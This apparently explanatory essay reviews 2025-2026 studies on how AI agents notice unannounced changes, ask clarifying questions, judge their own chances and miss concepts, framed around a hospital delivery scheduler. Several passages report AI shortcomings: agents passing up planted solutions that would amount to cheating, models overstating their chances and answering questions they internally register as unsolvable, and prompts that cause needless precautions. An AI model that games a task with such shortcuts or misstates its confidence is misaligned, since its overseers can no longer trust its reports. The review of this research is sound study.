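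Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that raising a concept is a matter of degree. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, but with the whole curve shifted towards driving. If the need for the car had settled the question, the models would have preferred driving at every distance. Six of them switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, did prefer driving at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The requirement influenced all seven models without deciding the answer, so a scheduler might likewise give the polish some weight, but too little to change the route.

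### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The scheduler also has to notice when something it relied on stops being true. Few tests examine this. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) points out that three widely used agent tests, WebArena, SWE-bench and OSWorld, keep the environment fixed. A few tests from 2026 change it without telling the agent.

The most detailed study, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026), had GPT-5.5 solve command-line tasks and identify the conditions each solution depended on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The researchers then removed one of those conditions, for example by making the folder read-only, but left another way to finish the task.

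Seven models attempted both versions. On the largest of three sets of tasks, their average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original version to 53.4% on the changed one, and GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the originals (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse after the change (61.9% against 74.7%).

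When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, so most of the loss came from having to discover and identify the change rather than from being unable to work around it. Noticing that something was wrong was often easier than identifying what had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%.

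The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, which designed the changes and judged the transcripts. Altered tasks were also included only if GPT-5.5 had solved them at least once. The changes involved permissions, software versions and similar matters that all of these models have probably learned about. The test therefore shows how well agents find a familiar cause in an unexpected place, but little about how they handle causes they have no concept of.

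*AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tests something closer to a missing concept, because its agents must discover an environment's hidden rules by experiment, and the rules may change without notice. The agents' descriptions of the rules and changes were often partly right but incomplete. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026), agents chose among similar tools, and which one was reliable changed partway through a session. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. The more capable models kept using the reliable tools but also used the others.

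Agents may also see something useful and ignore it. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. In another environment, over 90% of attempts included the agent seeing a notice that a certain command would return the full solution, but agents used the command in fewer than 7%. The agents might have been declining to cheat, so these results are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem.

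Training on altered tasks improves success on new ones. Ordinary training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 36.3% to 56.9% on Singh and colleagues' original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. When Singh and colleagues replaced half the training tasks with altered versions, success on new altered tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, with negligible loss on the originals. Having the model also label each action as inspecting, diagnosing, revising and so on raised success on the new altered tasks to 37.9%. The same automated process produced the alterations for both training and testing, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of alterations.

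### Asking about what the user left out

If a ward forgets to mention that a sample must stay cold, the scheduler could ask. Several 2026 tests measure whether agents ask such questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On information tasks, which had most of the omissions, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

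Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some questions about stated requirements were reasonable, because agents often asked for confirmation when a user had requested a review before any action. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement, they then met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on tasks that required an action. Among attempts at the same task, those with a question turned out better than those without for four models and worse for five.

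*AM-Bench* (2026), also from October, found that agents seldom asked for clarification when users left constraints unstated, and that asking would probably bring only limited gains in compliance. It advises users to specify in advance what an agent may read and change. For example, the hospital might let the scheduler read the cleaning rota but not edit it. This advice follows from the findings, but *AM-Bench* did not test it.

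Developers can train agents to ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. If half of the instructions were vague, it also asked needlessly about roughly 18% of the clear ones. An agent can catch most vague instructions by pestering people with questions, so judging correctly when to ask matters as much as asking often. HiL-Bench, a test described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask.

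A useful question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses this as one of two criteria for questions in programming tasks, along with how much the answer would improve the chance of success. A nurse can tell the scheduler how soon a sample is due, but probably not whether the floor is dry.

An agent also has to decide when it has asked enough questions. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) uses 1,080 pairs of medical cases based on clinical scoring systems. One case in each pair has an extra relevant fact, which doesn't change whether the case has enough information for a decision. Language models tended to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that they could decide. A scheduler with this bias might collect ten facts about lifts and visitors and conclude that it was ready to decide, though none of them concerned the floor.

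### Judging its own chances

An agent's estimate of its chance of success should cover every way of failing, including those it hasn't thought of. Suppose the scheduler lists five causes of a late delivery, gives each a 2% chance, and forecasts that 90% of deliveries will be on time. If only 70% are, its total allowance for failure is too small, but the record doesn't show whether the five numbers are too low or the list lacks a sixth cause.

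*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested GPT, Claude and Llama models by having them first estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models did not generally make better estimates, except among the Claude models.

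The models then had to choose whether to accept work contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could fulfil half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Over nine offers, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and earned more, mostly because it became more cautious. Its calibration improved only slightly, and it got no better at picking the contracts it could fulfil. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

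On longer programming tasks, ten models revised their estimates of their chances of success after each step. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026. Extended reasoning was also switched off in the first two experiments so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances.

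Similar problems appear when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that were, for example, underspecified, out of date or based on a false premise. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but often answer it anyway.

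Engineers might therefore look for signs of error inside the network. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a mistake planted in an earlier step. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity distinguished the problems with planted mistakes from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, though the models almost never expressed doubt. But the same classifier could not predict which mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

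Such a classifier would help the scheduler if someone had entered a wrong time in the rota. It is less clear how it could help with an omission, because a timetable can leave out the floor without containing any false statement.

Another approach is to ask the model the same thing several times and check whether its answers agree. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool calls, the commands by which an agent uses other software. If repeated calls vary too much, the filter withholds them and the agent responds "I don't know". The score is the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, with no penalty for abstaining. The filter raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.025 to 0.229 on requests for which no available tool was suitable, but only from −0.10 to −0.01 on simple Java requests.

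The filter misses errors that a model repeats. In one example, a model had to average a list of decimals and called a tool for whole numbers all five times. A scheduler that never mentions the floor may also choose corridor A five times out of five, and the filter will treat that agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Certificates of ignorance

*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, June 2026) reports an attempt to make a model describe what it lacks. When a question spans two fields, such as biology and economics, the model produces a certificate instead of an answer. In it, the model names the gap between the fields, lists the concepts an answer needs, proposes a search query, and states its confidence that it is ignorant.

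Sahoo used Qwen3-14B to combine questions from seven fields into 7,347 new ones, then trained the same model to write certificates. On 735 questions that it hadn't trained on, 99.46% of certificates had the right format and nearly all listed at least four concepts. These figures measure only form, since four irrelevant concepts would score as well as four relevant ones. Word overlap with reference concepts rose only from 0.0421 to 0.0436. A separate classifier sorted questions into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns by how much a model's answers varied across rephrasings of the question. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

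The dataset seems to contain questions that are hard, or that merely combine two subjects, rather than unknown unknowns. The model that wrote the questions also named the concepts needed to answer them, so it could represent those concepts. It kept a question if its confidence that the question was an unknown unknown exceeded 0.4, which is a weak substitute for evidence that it could not answer. All 735 test questions came from the supposedly unanswerable group, so the results don't show how often the model would issue a needless certificate for a question it could answer.

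A better test of missing concepts would use facts that the testers know and the model could not have learned, such as events after its training or invented rules. Even then, a certificate could reasonably describe only the area where the gap lies. If the scheduler reported that it had no information on how the new coating affects rubber, that effect would already be a known unknown.

### Asking an agent what it has missed

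The best evidence on prompting an agent for concepts it has not raised comes from Li and colleagues, and it is discouraging. With such a prompt, the hospital could instruct the scheduler to list, before choosing a route, everything that must be true for a delivery to succeed.

In an earlier and less carefully matched set of 500 questions, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. However, Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden requirement, which the prompt was supposed to help with, and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on questions where the requirement was absent.

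On the 100 matched pairs, listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's success where a requirement applied by only 0.4 percentage points, while raising needless caution by 4.9 points. Suppose these rates carried over to the scheduler and a hidden requirement applied to one delivery in 20. In 1,000 deliveries, the prompt would prevent 0.2 omissions and cause about 47 needless precautions. That could be worthwhile only if an omission did more than 200 times as much harm as a needless precaution. The 0.4-point gain is also small enough that it may not be real.

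Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons, testing three prompts on each of four models. Selectivity improved reliably in only one, rising by just 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 broke the goal into steps. A further prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model then acted as if the requirement nearly always applied. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, so other wordings might work better.

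Prompts can also lose their effect in realistic conditions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials with a short prompt that gave its reasoning a fixed structure. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The result covers only one question, but a hospital's scheduler would also have long instructions.

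Very few tests appear to compare the factors an agent lists with those that matter to the decision. *IDEA* (2026), a method for making language models' decisions easier to inspect and edit, prompts a model to identify aspects of a situation that an existing list of factors leaves out. In its example, the list includes budget limits but omits growing demand for cloud services. A proper test would need many decisions for which experts had agreed on the full list of factors, and would count irrelevant additions as well as omissions.

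Agents have done better when given the missing fact than when asked to find it, both in Li and colleagues' test and when Singh and colleagues disclosed a change. The hospital would probably gain more from attaching the cleaning rota to every request than from asking the scheduler each time what it has left out, but somebody must first realise that the rota matters. A list of suggestions from the scheduler might help people realise this if they read it once, before the system goes into use. A cleaner could cross out most of 50 suggestions in a few minutes, so that the needless ones would not cause a detour on every delivery.
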